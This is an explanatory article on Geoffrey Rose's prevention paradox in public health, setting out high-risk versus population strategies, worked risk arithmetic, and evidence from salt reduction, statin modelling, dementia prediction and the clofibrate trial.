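# Upstream prevention in public health and the prevention paradox

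## What the prevention paradox says, and the arithmetic behind it

The prevention paradox is an observation about public health: a measure can do a great deal of good for a population while doing almost nothing for each person who takes part. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist who studied heart disease, described it in 1981 and made it part of a general theory of prevention in a paper of 1985. (Epidemiology is the study of how often diseases occur, in whom, and why.)

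Rose contrasted two ways of preventing illness. A high-risk strategy finds the people most likely to fall ill and acts on them alone, as when a doctor prescribes tablets to patients with high blood pressure. A population strategy lowers everyone's risk a little, for example by changing a price, a product or the environment. Rose argued that the population strategy often prevents more illness, because a large share of illness occurs among the many people at ordinary risk. But most of those people were never going to get the disease, so they have little to gain from the measure and little reason to welcome it.

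Whether Rose's argument holds for a particular disease depends largely on simple arithmetic, which requires some vocabulary.

### Levels of prevention

Health researchers sort preventive measures in two ways, by when they act and by whom they reach.

The older scheme classifies prevention by timing and dates from the work of the US Commission on Chronic Illness in the 1950s. Primary prevention stops a disease from starting. Secondary prevention detects a disease early, usually before the person notices symptoms, and stops it from getting worse. Tertiary prevention limits disability and complications in people who are already ill. Later writers added primordial prevention, which comes before primary prevention and keeps the risk factor itself from becoming common. *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* (Frank, 2022) traces that term to a 1978 article by Strasser and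 gives the example of taking salt out of processed food, which acts before anyone has developed high blood pressure.

Gordon, an official at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed the newer scheme in an editorial, *An Operational Classification of Disease Prevention* (1983). It classifies measures by who should receive them. A universal measure, such as an adequate diet, is desirable for everybody. A selective measure, such as rabies vaccination for vets, suits a group whose risk is above average and whose members anyone can recognise by age, sex or occupation. An indicated measure suits only people in whom an examination has found a warning sign, such as high blood pressure. Gordon kept the word "prevention" for people who are not yet suffering from the disease, which removes most of the tertiary level.

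Smoking and lung disease can illustrate both schemes.

| Measure | Level | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on tobacco advertising, so that fewer teenagers start | Primordial | Universal |
| A public campaign urging smokers to quit | Primary | Universal |
| Help to quit for asbestos workers, whose risk of lung cancer is higher | Primary | Selective |
| Help to quit for a smoker who feels well but does badly on a breathing test | Primary | Indicated |
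| Scans for early lung cancer in long-term heavy smokers | Secondary | Selective |
| Rehabilitation after surgery for lung cancer | Tertiary | Outside Gordon's scheme |

Primary prevention appears in the table with all three kinds of recipient, so a measure's timing does not determine whom it reaches. People still confuse the two schemes. The Institute of Medicine's *Reducing Risks for Mental Disorders* (1994) criticised a "simplistic blending" of them, in which writers treat "indicated" as another word for "secondary". Frank assigns primordial prevention to Rose's population strategy and the other three levels to the high-risk strategy. That works for blood pressure, but less well for the Institute of Medicine's classic case of primary prevention, the removal of the handle from London's Broad Street water pump during a cholera epidemic, which protected a whole neighbourhood without anyone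 examining the residents.

The boundaries between the levels are not firm either. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* classes keeping teenagers from smoking as primordial prevention, while *Successes of Prevention* classes it as primary. Gordon's objection was more fundamental: the older scheme depends on knowing when a disease begins, and nobody knows exactly when chronic diseases do. A heart attack might begin with the first pain, or with damage to the arteries in youth. He also noticed that raised blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol are logically alike, since none of them hurts and each predicts later health problems. Yet doctors called the first two diseases and the third a risk factor. He worried, too, that "secondary" sounds second-rate, even though treating a small group at high risk may well be the best available plan.

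### Where "upstream" comes from

Population measures are often called "upstream" prevention. The word comes from *A Case For Refocusing Upstream* (McKinlay, 1975), which took it from a story told by McKinlay's friend Irving Zola. A physician beside a fast river hears a drowning man cry for help. He pulls the man out and revives him, then hears another cry, and another. He is so busy rescuing people that he has no time "to see who the hell is upstream pushing them all in".

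McKinlay, a sociologist addressing a conference on heart disease, drew the lesson that medicine spends most of its effort downstream, on people already in the water. In his account, those "pushing" people in were the "manufacturers of illness", meaning companies and interest groups whose ordinary business makes people sick as a by-product. Food was his main example, and he pointed out that Coca-Cola alone had spent $71 million on advertising in 1971. He thought one effective health law was probably worth a great many separate health programmes.

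In *Who the hell is upstream pushing them all in?*, van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) find that public health writers now commonly speak of people *falling* into the river rather than being pushed, so the story no longer has a culprit. This affects the choice of response, since a fence helps people who stumble but does much less about somebody who pushes. They also fault the original image because a river is a natural hazard, whereas political and commercial decisions shape the conditions in which people get ill, and they suggest that a canal would be a closer comparison.

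In its neutral sense, "upstream" means early in the chain of causes that ends in harm, and "downstream" means close to the harm. A measure's position in this chain is separate from how many people it covers. Seat belts cover every driver but act far downstream, during the crash, while a housing grant for a few families acts far upstream.

### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Rose's theory starts from a question he used to put to medical students: why did this patient get this disease at this time? To answer it, researchers compare sick people with healthy people from the same population.

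Rose saw that this method can miss a cause to which everyone is equally exposed. Suppose that everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day. Smoking could not explain why some people got lung cancer and others did not, because both groups would smoke equally. Researchers would find that the patients differed genetically from healthy people and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. In a sense they would be right, since genes would determine which smokers got it, but they would have missed that smoking was the reason so many people did.

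Rose distinguished the causes of cases, which explain why one person falls ill and a neighbour does not, from the causes of incidence, which explain why one population has a higher rate of new cases than another. Comparing people within a population cannot reveal a cause that reaches everyone equally, however strong it is. Rose gave the example of drinking water. British towns with softer water tended to have more deaths from heart disease, but the pattern vanished within Scotland because all Scottish water is soft. Rose called the effect of soft water only a possible one. He made the same point about blood pressure, which varies about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, but around a much lower average.

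Frank's historical example is pellagra, a disease of the skin, gut and mind that spread through the southern United States from 1906 and killed thousands. Many doctors thought it was an infection. Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service noticed that staff in the worst-affected asylums and orphanages never got it, and that the inmates lived on corn meal, biscuits and molasses. In 1914 and 1915 he improved the diet in two orphanages and part of an asylum, and by the next spring the disease had gone. When his money ran out, pellagra returned, affecting 40% of the children at one orphanage.

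Poor diet explained who got pellagra but not why the epidemic began when it did. Southerners told Goldberger that poor families there had eaten the same food for generations. Frank attributes the timing, on strong but circumstantial evidence, to the Beall degerminator, a machine patented at the start of the century. It removed the germ from corn so that the meal would keep longer, and most of the vitamin B3 was lost with it. Families who still ground their corn between stones fared better than mill workers who had to buy from the company store. A survey of the mill towns alone would have correctly found that the poorest people were the most likely to fall ill, but it would not have pointed to the degerminator.

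### The two strategies, as Rose weighed them

Rose saw five advantages in the high-risk strategy, so it is not quite fair that he is sometimes remembered as its opponent. The intervention suits the person, because someone with a bad result on a breathing test has a special reason to stop smoking. That reason also motivates patients. Doctors are motivated too, because they dislike pressing advice on people who never asked for it. Limited time and money go where the need is greatest. And if a treatment has the same side effects for everybody, the people with the most to gain get the best balance of benefit against harm.

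Rose's evidence on motivation came from his own trial. He and his colleagues screened about 20,000 male civil servants in London, selected about 1,500 smokers with other signs of heart or lung risk, and counselled a randomly chosen half. Many of the men quit smoking. Rose admitted that some of the effect came from the mystique of the equipment, and suspected that it also kept people awake at night.

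He weighed this against four drawbacks. Screening is expensive, has to go on for years, and tends to attract the people who need it least. The strategy is palliative because it leaves the cause in place, so each generation produces new people to find and treat. Goldberger's orphanages are a fair illustration. It also asks people to live differently from their friends and colleagues, and few people can keep that up.

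The remaining drawback is that prediction is weak. In the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project, 2% of the men had both the standard risk factors and signs of ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart). Over the next five years, 22% of these men had a heart attack, compared with 4% of all the men in the study. Even in this high-risk group, nearly four in five had no heart attack in that time. The group also accounted for only 12% of all the heart attacks, so a programme confined to it could not have prevented the other 88%.

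Rose listed three advantages of the population strategy. It is radical, meaning that it addresses the root of the problem. Its potential benefit to the population is large. It also suits the way people behave, because once not smoking is normal, people need little persuading not to smoke.

The paradox appears among its drawbacks. Each person gains little, so people are poorly motivated. Doctors are poorly motivated too, since an anti-smoking talk that works on 5 or 10% of patients feels like failure to someone used to curing people. Rose called another drawback, the balance of benefit and risk, "worrisome". When the expected benefit per person is tiny, a tiny harm can cancel it. He cited a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, which seems to have killed more people than it saved even though fatal complications occurred in only about 1 per 1,000 people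 a year.

Rose thought it was usually unnecessary to choose between the strategies. But he called the high-risk strategy an interim expedient, for use while the causes of incidence remain unknown or beyond control.

### Three ideas that share one name

Writers use "the prevention paradox" for at least three different claims, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Rose's own claim is that a measure that "brings much benefit to the population offers little to each participating individual". On the heart study's figures, a universal measure that cut every man's risk by a tenth would lower the average man's chance of a heart attack over five years from 4% to 3.6%. He would never notice the difference, and the measure would have to cover 250 men to prevent one heart attack. A treatment that halved the risk of the men in the most danger would lower each man's chance from 22% to 11%, and doctors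 would need to treat only about nine men to prevent one heart attack. Doctors call this figure the number needed to treat. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* uses it to explain the paradox: the rarer the outcome, the more people have to take part for one of them to benefit.

A second claim is that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Rose made this claim in the same paper, but he did not call it the prevention paradox, although others do. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* credits him with coining the term for exactly this pattern, and *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* joins the two claims with "in other words", as if they were the same. A clearer name for the pattern is the low-risk majority. It describes where cases occur before any intervention, and it can be absent where Rose's paradox is present.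 If 90% of cases came from 5% of people, a universal measure could still prevent many cases while doing almost nothing for the typical participant.

Recent research still often finds that most cases of a disease occur in people at low risk. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population sample for 29 years and concluded in *How many future dementia cases would be missed* that most future dementia arises in people at normal risk. Most people at high risk never developed it.

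The third claim is that when a precaution works, nothing happens, and people conclude that they never needed it. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg. It also mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as a disaster that never came, although this was partly because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Fineberg (2013), in *The Paradox of Disease Prevention*, lists the invisibility of success among the main obstacles to prevention. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Rose's name also became attached to this meaning, and *COVID-19*, an essay on redesigning health policy, calls undervalued hidden benefits a modern example of "Rose's prevention paradox".

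Rose did remark that success in preventive medicine is "marked by a non-event", so the link has some basis. But the claims are separate, because a benefit can go unnoticed without being small. If the Titanic had steered round the iceberg, some 1,500 more people would have lived, the largest benefit an individual can receive, and hardly any of them would have known. A quiet outcome can follow a pointless precaution as well as a successful one, so it doesn't show whether the precaution worked. Finding out takes some comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

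### The Down's syndrome table

Rose illustrated the low-risk majority with Down's syndrome, which becomes more likely as the mother gets older. The table below gives his figures for the risk and share of births at each maternal age. The last two columns follow by multiplication.

| Mother's age | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of births | Cases per 100,000 births (all ages) | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
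| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78% | 54.6 | 51% |
| 30–34 | 1.3 | 16% | 20.8 | 19% |
| 35–39 | 3.7 | 5% | 18.5 | 17% |
| 40–44 | 13.1 | 0.95% | 12.4 | 12% |
| 45 and over | 34.6 | 0.05% | 1.7 | 2% |
| All ages | 1.1 | 100% | 108 | 100% |

In the top row, mothers under 30 have 78,000 of every 100,000 births. At 0.7 cases per 1,000 births, that makes 54.6 cases, about half of the 108 cases in all rows, even though these mothers have the lowest risk. Mothers of 40 and over have 14 cases, or 13%.

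Rose's paper gives the overall risk as 1.5 per 1,000, but the figure calculated from the rows is 1.1. His published shares of cases are within about a percentage point of the ones here, so the error is probably confined to the overall figure and doesn't affect his argument.

The pattern depends on two ratios, one of risk and one of group size. The risk for mothers of 40 and over is about 20 times the risk for mothers under 30, but there are 78 times as many mothers under 30. Since 78 is nearly four times 20, the younger mothers account for nearly four times as many cases. A low-risk group produces more cases than a high-risk group whenever it outnumbers that group by a larger factor than their risks differ by.

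This does not always happen. If women had children later, 45% of births might be to mothers under 30, 32% to those aged 30–34, 18% to those aged 35–39 and 5% to those aged 40 or over. With Rose's risks at each age unchanged, the youngest group would then have only about 15% of cases and the oldest about a third.

### Relative risk and attributable fraction

The same arithmetic explains why a risk factor that greatly raises an individual's risk can account for little of the disease in a population. Relative risk, which is the risk in exposed people divided by the risk in unexposed people, measures how dangerous an exposure is to those who have it. To find how much disease the exposure accounts for, one also needs to know how common the exposure is.

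Call the relative risk R and the exposed share of the population q. If the risk without exposure is r, the risk across the whole population is r × [1 + q(R − 1)]. Take the exposure away and everyone's risk drops to r. The share of cases that disappears is the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = q(R − 1) ÷ [1 + q(R − 1)]

An exposure that multiplies risk by ten but affects 1% of people accounts for about 8% of cases, while one that raises risk by half but affects 60% of people accounts for 23%. If everybody has the tenfold exposure, the fraction reaches 90%. This is Rose's hypothetical world in which everyone smokes, where nearly all the disease comes from a single cause but researchers cannot find it by comparing people within the population. The formula assumes that the exposure causes the disease, since removing an exposure that merely accompanies the cause would prevent no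 cases.

Policy can go wrong when people look only at relative risk. *The concept of prevention* (Starfield, Hyde and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of tuberculosis in Russia. The risk factors for an individual included poverty, time in prison, drug misuse and crowded housing. The two that mattered most for the population were unemployment and raw milk, and raw milk was not on the individual list.

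### The break-even rule

It is now possible to say when a universal measure prevents more cases than a high-risk programme. Four quantities are enough:

- s is the share of all cases that arise in the high-risk group.
- c is the share of that group that the programme reaches.
- e is the fraction of cases that it prevents among the people reached.
- p is the fraction of all cases that the universal measure prevents.

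Suppose a population would have N cases if nobody did anything. The high-risk group has s × N of them. If the people reached are typical of their group, s × c × N of those cases are within the programme's reach, and it prevents s × c × e × N. The universal measure prevents p × N. Cancel the N, and the universal measure prevents more cases when

p > s × c × e

The right-hand side can never exceed s. For a disease distributed like the one in Rose's table, with 13% of cases in the high-risk group, a programme that reached everyone in the group and never failed would prevent 13% of cases. One that reached 60% of the group and prevented half of their cases would prevent about 4%, so a universal measure with an effect of 5% would do better. If the high-risk group had 80% of cases, the same programme would prevent 24% of all cases, and few universal measures prevent that many. *Gains in life expectancy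 in the Australian population* also acknowledges that the high-risk approach can be more efficient where many cases arise in a high-risk group.

Whether a high-risk programme prevents more heart attacks than a universal measure depends heavily on how "high risk" is defined. In the British study, men with both ischaemia and risk factors had 12% of the heart attacks, so halving their risk would prevent 6% of the total, less than the 10% from the imagined universal measure. All men with ischaemia, with or without risk factors, made up 16% of the men and had 41% of the heart attacks. Halving their risk would prevent about 20% of the total, more than the universal measure, but would mean treating eight times as many men as in the narrower group. Solving the rule for c shows that the programme must reach at least 49% of the men with ischaemia to match the universal measure.

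*Effectiveness of Community-Wide and Individual High-Risk Strategies to Prevent Diabetes* used this sort of calculation to model both strategies in Ontario adults without diabetes. For the community-wide strategy, the model lowered everyone's weight slightly and re-estimated how many people would develop the disease within five years. For the individual strategy, it varied the share of people reached among those with a five-year risk above 10%. Better prediction helps the high-risk strategy by raising s, but the gain is limited. According to *On the utilization of polygenic risk scores for therapeutic targeting*, a highly effective treatment aimed at the 5% to 20% of people with the greatest genetic risk could prevent between a fifth and a third of all cases of a rare condition, but preventing half would require better predictors than now exist.

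In practice, the two sides are often less even than the formula suggests. Rose remarked that screening attracts the people who need it least, so those reached are not typical of their group and the programme prevents fewer cases than s × c × e implies. *The High-benefit Approach* points out that the people at highest risk are not always the ones who benefit from treatment, so e is also uncertain. The value of p is hard to measure because a universal intervention leaves no comparison group. If the intervention removes an exposure, the attributable fraction at least sets an upper limit on p.

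If the universal measure cuts every group's risk by the same proportion, using both approaches prevents p + (1 − p) × s × c × e of all cases. With the heart figures and full coverage, that is about 28%, more than either approach prevents alone.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares numbers of cases and nothing else. A universal measure can win by that standard and still be a bad idea.

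The value of p does not reflect cost or burden, such as a daily inconvenience to each of ten thousand people. Gordon's classification handles this better, because he recommended a measure for everybody only when the benefits outweigh the costs and risks for everybody. He observed that indicated measures are usually neither harmless nor cheap, and that doctors would otherwise offer them more widely.

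Side effects can reverse this result. Suppose the imagined universal measure were a pill with clofibrate's rate of fatal complications. If 10,000 men took it for five years, it would prevent 40 heart attacks and kill about 50 men. If only the 200 men in the most danger took a pill with the same complication rate, and it halved their risk, it would prevent more than 20 heart attacks and kill about one man. Rose therefore distinguished between removing something harmful and adding something protective. There is some presumption that removing an abnormal exposure, such as cigarette smoke or polluted air, is safe, but anyone who proposes adding a drug or a vaccine bears the burden of proof.

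Later medical practice did not always follow the distinction. *Combating Disease Mongering* says that Rose's argument won general acceptance while his warnings "seem to have been lost". Starfield and colleagues similarly complain that doctors have used his reasoning to justify treating individuals in clinics, which he never intended. As experts lowered the thresholds for high blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, 97% of Americans aged 50 and over came to have at least one of the three. Lowering the thresholds turns nearly everyone into a patient, which pushes s in the rule towards 1 and makes the high-risk strategy look excellent.

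The rule also doesn't account for who benefits, and total cases can fall while the gap in health between groups grows. *Empirical design of population health strategies* reports an objection by Frohlich and Potvin, who argued that a population measure can widen health inequalities if people already at lower risk gain the most from it.

The arithmetic leaves out consent, and this is the hardest omission to repair. Tesser (2024), in *Uma articulação conceitual para boas práticas preventivas (ou para a prevenção quaternária)*, compares prevention with ordinary treatment. A sick patient who accepts a risky operation bears the harm and receives the benefit, and can weigh one against the other. In prevention, only the few who would have fallen ill benefit, while everyone who takes part is exposed to the possible harms. Tesser doubts that the usual standard of consent carries over, especially because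 a doctor who offers a preventive measure is already nudging the patient to accept it. The patient can still decline that offer, but individuals can't decline a change to the water supply or to the salt in bread. Population strategies reach people whom no clinic would find because they don't depend on each person's agreement.

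## Blood pressure, salt and cholesterol: the original case

Rose developed his theory while studying heart disease, and his main examples were blood pressure and cholesterol. Both vary smoothly from person to person, and the danger rises gradually with them, so any line between "normal" and "high" is partly a convention. Doctors measure blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg) and give two figures. The higher one, the systolic pressure, is the pressure when the heart contracts. A common definition of hypertension, or high blood pressure, is a systolic pressure of 140 mm Hg or more.

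### Whole populations that differ

Rose compared London civil servants with Kenyan nomads. Average blood pressure was so much higher among the civil servants that hypertension was common among them and absent among the nomads. He drew a starker contrast for cholesterol between East Finland, where heart disease was very common, and Japan, where it was rare. The two populations' cholesterol levels barely overlapped.

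Rose attributed the difference to national diet. He conceded that researchers had found it almost impossible to link people's cholesterol to what they ate within a country, although comparisons between countries showed strong links. His theory predicts that pattern, since people in the same country tend to eat alike. But countries also differ in wealth, work and medical care, so comparing them gives weaker evidence that diet is the cause than the strong links suggest.

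He also used data from the Framingham Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, to estimate that lowering everybody's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. This projection assumes that people whose pressure comes down then have the same risk as people whose pressure was always lower.

Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, looked for the same pattern in 52 populations from 32 countries, using adult samples from Intersalt, an international study of blood pressure. They compared each population's average with the share of people above a fixed cutoff. A correlation of 1 would mean that the average predicted the share perfectly. The correlation was 0.85 for average blood pressure and hypertension, 0.94 for average body weight and obesity, 0.97 for average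 alcohol intake and heavy drinking, and 0.78 for average and very high sodium intake. They concluded that such distributions move up and down as a whole, and that a population therefore shares responsibility for its extreme members.

Some of that correlation arises because heavy drinkers count toward the average, so a country with many of them will have a high average even if everyone else drinks little. The data also compare different populations at one time, so they can't show that the share of people at the extreme will fall if a government brings the average down.

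### Why a small shift has a large effect at the extreme

If the whole distribution moves together, a small fall in average blood pressure can greatly reduce the number of people with very high pressure. Suppose that blood pressure follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve and that 5% of people lie above some cut-off, which puts the cut-off 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average; suppose it is 16 mm Hg. If everyone's pressure falls by 4 mm Hg, a quarter of a standard deviation, the same cut-off is then 1.895 standard deviations above the new average. Only 2.9% of people now lie above it, 42% fewer than before.

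The further out the cut-off lies, the larger the proportional fall:

| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the old average | Share above it before | Share above it after | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 10.6% | 33% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 2.9% | 42% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.06% | 57% |

The calculation assumes that the people above the cut-off belong to the same distribution as everyone else and move with it. If four-fifths of them instead had a separate disorder, and their pressure did not respond to whatever lowered everyone else's, the same shift would halve only the remaining fifth. The share of the population above the cut-off would then fall from 5% to about 4.5%.

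The spread has to stay the same, too. If people with moderate levels respond to a campaign and people with extreme levels ignore it, the average falls but the distribution gets wider. If the average falls by a quarter of a standard deviation and the spread grows by 15%, the share above the cut-off is still almost exactly 5%. So a falling average is not enough to show that a population strategy has reached the people in most danger; that also requires counting how many people remain above the cut-off.

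### Salt

Salt was the obvious candidate for changing a population's blood pressure, since most people in rich countries eat a lot of it and much of it is already in the food they buy. Intersalt's researchers measured intake by collecting urine for 24 hours, because most of the sodium people consume leaves the body in urine. *Intersalt revisited*, a later analysis of the same data, found that populations that excreted 100 millimoles more sodium a day (about 6 grams of salt) had a typical systolic pressure 5 to 7 mm Hg higher. In those populations, the difference in pressure between people aged 25 and people aged 55 was also 10 to 11 mm Hg greater. The reanalysis found a strong link among individuals as well, which the original study had underestimated.

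From 2003 the UK's Food Standards Agency pressed manufacturers to cut the salt in bread, soups and other processed food in steps too small for customers to taste. In England, average salt intake, measured by urine surveys, fell from about 9.5 grams a day at the start to about 8.1 grams in 2011. Over the same years average systolic pressure fell by about 3 mm Hg, and the death rate from stroke fell by about 42%.

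The salt programme does not explain all of this. At the rate Intersalt found, a cut of 1.4 grams should lower systolic pressure by 1.2 to 1.7 mm Hg, about half the fall found in the surveys. Rose himself estimated from the Framingham data that a fall of 3 mm Hg would prevent only about a tenth of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. By 2011, people in England also smoked less, had lower cholesterol and got better treatment. The programme did cut salt intake without asking anyone to change their habits, as a population strategy is meant to, but there was no comparable population without the programme to show how much of the improvement it caused.

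The Salt Substitute and Stroke Study, which reported in 2021, randomly assigned 600 villages in rural China to keep using ordinary salt or to switch to a mixture in which potassium chloride replaced a quarter of the sodium chloride. Each of the roughly 21,000 participants either had a history of stroke or was at least 60 with high blood pressure. Over nearly five years, those with the substitute had systolic pressure about 3 mm Hg lower, 14% fewer strokes and 12% fewer deaths than those using ordinary salt.

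This is much stronger evidence that changing the salt in people's kitchens saves lives. It is weaker support for the population strategy, because the researchers chose people at high risk. About 45 in every 1,000 participants using ordinary salt died each year, and a young, healthy population would have far fewer deaths to prevent. The potassium in the substitute can also be dangerous for people with serious kidney disease. The researchers tried to exclude them from the trial, but a government that put the substitute in every shop could not control who ate it.

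### The challenge from better treatment

Rose had compared his population strategy with the medicine of his day, in which doctors treated people whose cholesterol was above a threshold. By the 2000s doctors had better drugs, the statins, and a better way of choosing patients, which was to estimate each person's overall risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors.

In *Revisiting Rose*, Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006) repeated his comparison with the new methods, using a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults. They modelled three strategies. The first lowered everyone's cholesterol by 2%. The second gave statins to everyone with total cholesterol above Rose's threshold of 6.2 millimoles per litre. The third followed New Zealand's guidelines, which recommended statins for people at high overall risk, including anyone with at least a 15% chance of cardiovascular disease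 within ten years. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Strategy | Share of adults aged 20–74 covered | Deaths prevented per 100,000 adults over ten years | Adults covered per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol 2% lower for everyone | 100% | 42 | About 2,400 |
| Statins for high cholesterol | 11.1% | 125 | About 90 |
| Statins for high overall risk | 12.9% | 290 | About 44 |

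Across Canada, the universal measure would prevent 5,160 deaths and the overall-risk strategy 35,800. The drug figures are based on every patient taking the tablets, and in practice some do not. But the universal measure matched the overall-risk strategy only when adherence to the tablets fell to 16%.

The two drug strategies covered similar numbers of people, but the one based on overall risk prevented more than twice as many deaths because it selected different people. Two thirds of those at high overall risk had cholesterol below the old threshold. In terms of the break-even rule, combining the risk factors had greatly increased the share of cases inside the high-risk group. Manuel and colleagues found that more than half of Canadian adults had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying of heart disease within ten years, and that together they accounted for only 0.5% of the predicted deaths.

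The damage to Rose's argument depends on the 2% figure. Manuel and colleagues took it from a study of 21 countries, in which average cholesterol had fallen by about that much in ten years. If deaths prevented are proportional to the fall in cholesterol, the universal measure would have to lower cholesterol by about 14% to match perfect use of statins by people at high overall risk, or by about 7% if half of those patients took them. Emberson's group had found in favour of the population strategy by assuming 10% falls in both cholesterol and blood pressure. Manuel and colleagues objected that no community programme had lowered cholesterol by 10%. They also pointed out that Emberson's group had left out people who already had heart disease, who accounted for 35% of the deaths in Manuel's model.

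The ten-year window also favours treatment. Many of the Canadians at tiny risk were young. A woman of 25 has almost no chance of dying of heart disease before she is 35, but she may well die of it at 75, and what she eats in the meantime affects that chance. Rose used to joke that his own risk factors were so low that he would be very surprised to die suddenly, until he realised that heart disease was the most common cause of death even for men like him. He concluded that where a disease is so widespread, nobody is really at low risk.

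Rod Jackson, a New Zealand epidemiologist who co-wrote the editorial accompanying the Canadian paper, argued for targeting two years later, when the English Department of Health planned to screen all adults over 40. According to a summary by bpac, a New Zealand organisation that advises family doctors, he argued that people who have already had a heart attack or stroke are easy to find and usually motivated, and that most of them were not getting all the drugs they needed. For everyone else, he expected newer equations that included deprivation and ethnicity to make targeting more precise. Jackson's side accepted that lower thresholds would bring in many more patients and more work for doctors, and suggested a single daily pill combining several drugs as a way to cope. In *Will screening individuals at high risk of cardiovascular events deliver large benefits*, Capewell (2008) argued that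 it would not. He called the evidence for the high-risk approach disappointing and thought population-wide measures would be more cost effective.

Manuel and colleagues did not choose between the two strategies and recommended using both. But their figures are strong evidence that, over ten years, giving a good drug to a well-chosen eighth of the population could prevent more heart deaths than a very small change across the whole population. Rose's strategy needs a bigger change or a longer period to prevent as many. It may be cheaper, though. Statins alone accounted for about 1% of Canada's health spending, not counting visits and laboratory tests, while the whole public health sector received about 2% for all the diseases it dealt with.

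### Dementia and the limits of prediction

Heart disease is unusually easy to predict, and dementia is harder. Walsh and colleagues applied five established dementia risk scores to about 30,000 people in Norfolk, England, aged 40 to 79 when the study began. Over the following 29 years, 12.5% developed dementia at least five years after joining. The fifth of participants ranked at highest risk by the best score accounted for 32% of these cases. The highest-risk tenth accounted for at most 16%.

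People in the top fifth were only about one and a half times as likely as average to be among the cases. A prevention programme that reached 60% of them and prevented half of the dementia among those it reached would avoid under 10% of all cases. The score based only on things people can change, such as smoking, inactivity and high blood pressure, was the least predictive. Its top group made up 8.3% of participants and 9.8% of cases, little better than random selection. Carrying the APOE ε4 gene variant was more informative, since about 44% of cases occurred in carriers. But nearly three in ten people carried it, and about 80% of carriers did not develop dementia during the study.

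Two weaknesses of the study exaggerate the majority of dementia cases that came from low-risk people. The researchers scored everyone only once, at the start, whereas a real programme could test people again as they aged. People with high scores were also more likely to die during the study, and some of them would have developed dementia had they lived. Separately, hospital, mental health and death records may have missed up to 40% of cases, though Walsh and colleagues had reason to think most of these were recorded late rather than concentrated in one group.

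Walsh and colleagues conclude that prevention may have to reach the whole population. Their data show that a high-risk programme would miss most cases, but not that any universal measure would prevent more, which depends on finding one that works.

Artificial intelligence may make better scores possible. Delphi-2M, a model published in 2025, has a design similar to that of text-generating programs but predicts a person's next illnesses from their medical history. Its developers trained it on the records of about 400,000 people in Britain and tested it on 1.9 million in Denmark. It estimates the risk of more than 1,000 diseases at once, about as accurately as existing tools that each predict a single disease. SleepFM, which a group at Stanford published in January 2026, predicts about 130 conditions from one night of sleep laboratory recordings.

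Researchers often grade a risk score by the chance that it ranks somebody who later falls ill above somebody who doesn't. Guessing would get 0.5 and perfect ranking would get 1. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76. If the disease is rare, and the scores of people who later fall ill and those who don't follow normal curves with the same spread, a grade of 0.76 means that the highest-scoring tenth of the population contains about 39% of future cases. With a grade of 0.9, which would be excellent, that tenth contains about 70%.

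The same programme, which reaches 60% of the high-risk group and prevents half of the cases among those it reaches, would prevent about 12% of all cases with the first score and 21% with the second. With a perfect score it would prevent 30%, and it could then prevent more only by reaching more people or treating them more effectively. Better prediction therefore strengthens the case for the high-risk strategy, substantially for some diseases, but a universal measure that prevented a third of all cases would still prevent more.

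Rose also made the older point that data from one population can hide the cause of its high rate of disease. If a model is trained on data from a country where everyone eats too much salt, the data will include no one who eats less for comparison. The model may predict very well which people will have strokes without showing that salt is responsible.

### The clofibrate trial

Two British researchers, Wald and Law, proposed a "polypill" containing six drugs at low doses. They argued that heart disease would fall by 80% if everyone over 55 took it daily. Age, instead of a risk score, would determine who was treated. This would be a population strategy that relied on medicine, and Rose had particular reason to be wary of that combination because of the clofibrate trial, the fullest warning in this literature of what can happen when doctors treat large numbers of healthy people.

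*A co-operative trial in the primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1978) reports a trial that began in 1965 in Edinburgh, Budapest and Prague. Doctors already knew that people with high cholesterol had more heart disease, but not whether lowering it would help. They thought few people in a rich society would keep to the diet required, but clofibrate lowered cholesterol and seemed free from serious side effects. The investigators recruited healthy volunteers aged 30 to 59 from blood donor lists, electoral rolls and advertisements. From the third with the highest cholesterol, they randomly assigned 5,331 men to clofibrate and 5,296 to identical capsules of olive oil. A further 5,118 men with low cholesterol also took olive oil, for comparison. Neither the men nor their doctors knew which capsules each man was taking.

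The investigators had hoped to reduce cholesterol by 15% and heart attacks by about 30%. Cholesterol fell by 9% and heart attacks by 20%, with 167 first attacks in the clofibrate group against 208 among the high-cholesterol men given olive oil. This supported the idea that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks. But the whole difference was in nonfatal attacks, with 131 in the clofibrate group and 174 in the olive oil group. Fatal first attacks were almost equal, at 36 and 34.

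During the trial and the year after each man left it, 162 men in the clofibrate group and 127 in the olive oil group died from all causes. The annual death rates were 4.9 and 3.8 per 1,000 men, and the difference is Rose's figure of about 1 per 1,000. Six of the 35 extra deaths were from heart disease, and most of the others were from cancer or miscellaneous medical causes. Diseases of the liver, gall bladder and intestines, including cancers there, killed 19 men on clofibrate and 7 on olive oil. The drug also caused gallstones. Of the men taking it, 59 had their gall bladders removed, against 24 in the control group, and three of the 59 died around the time of the operation.

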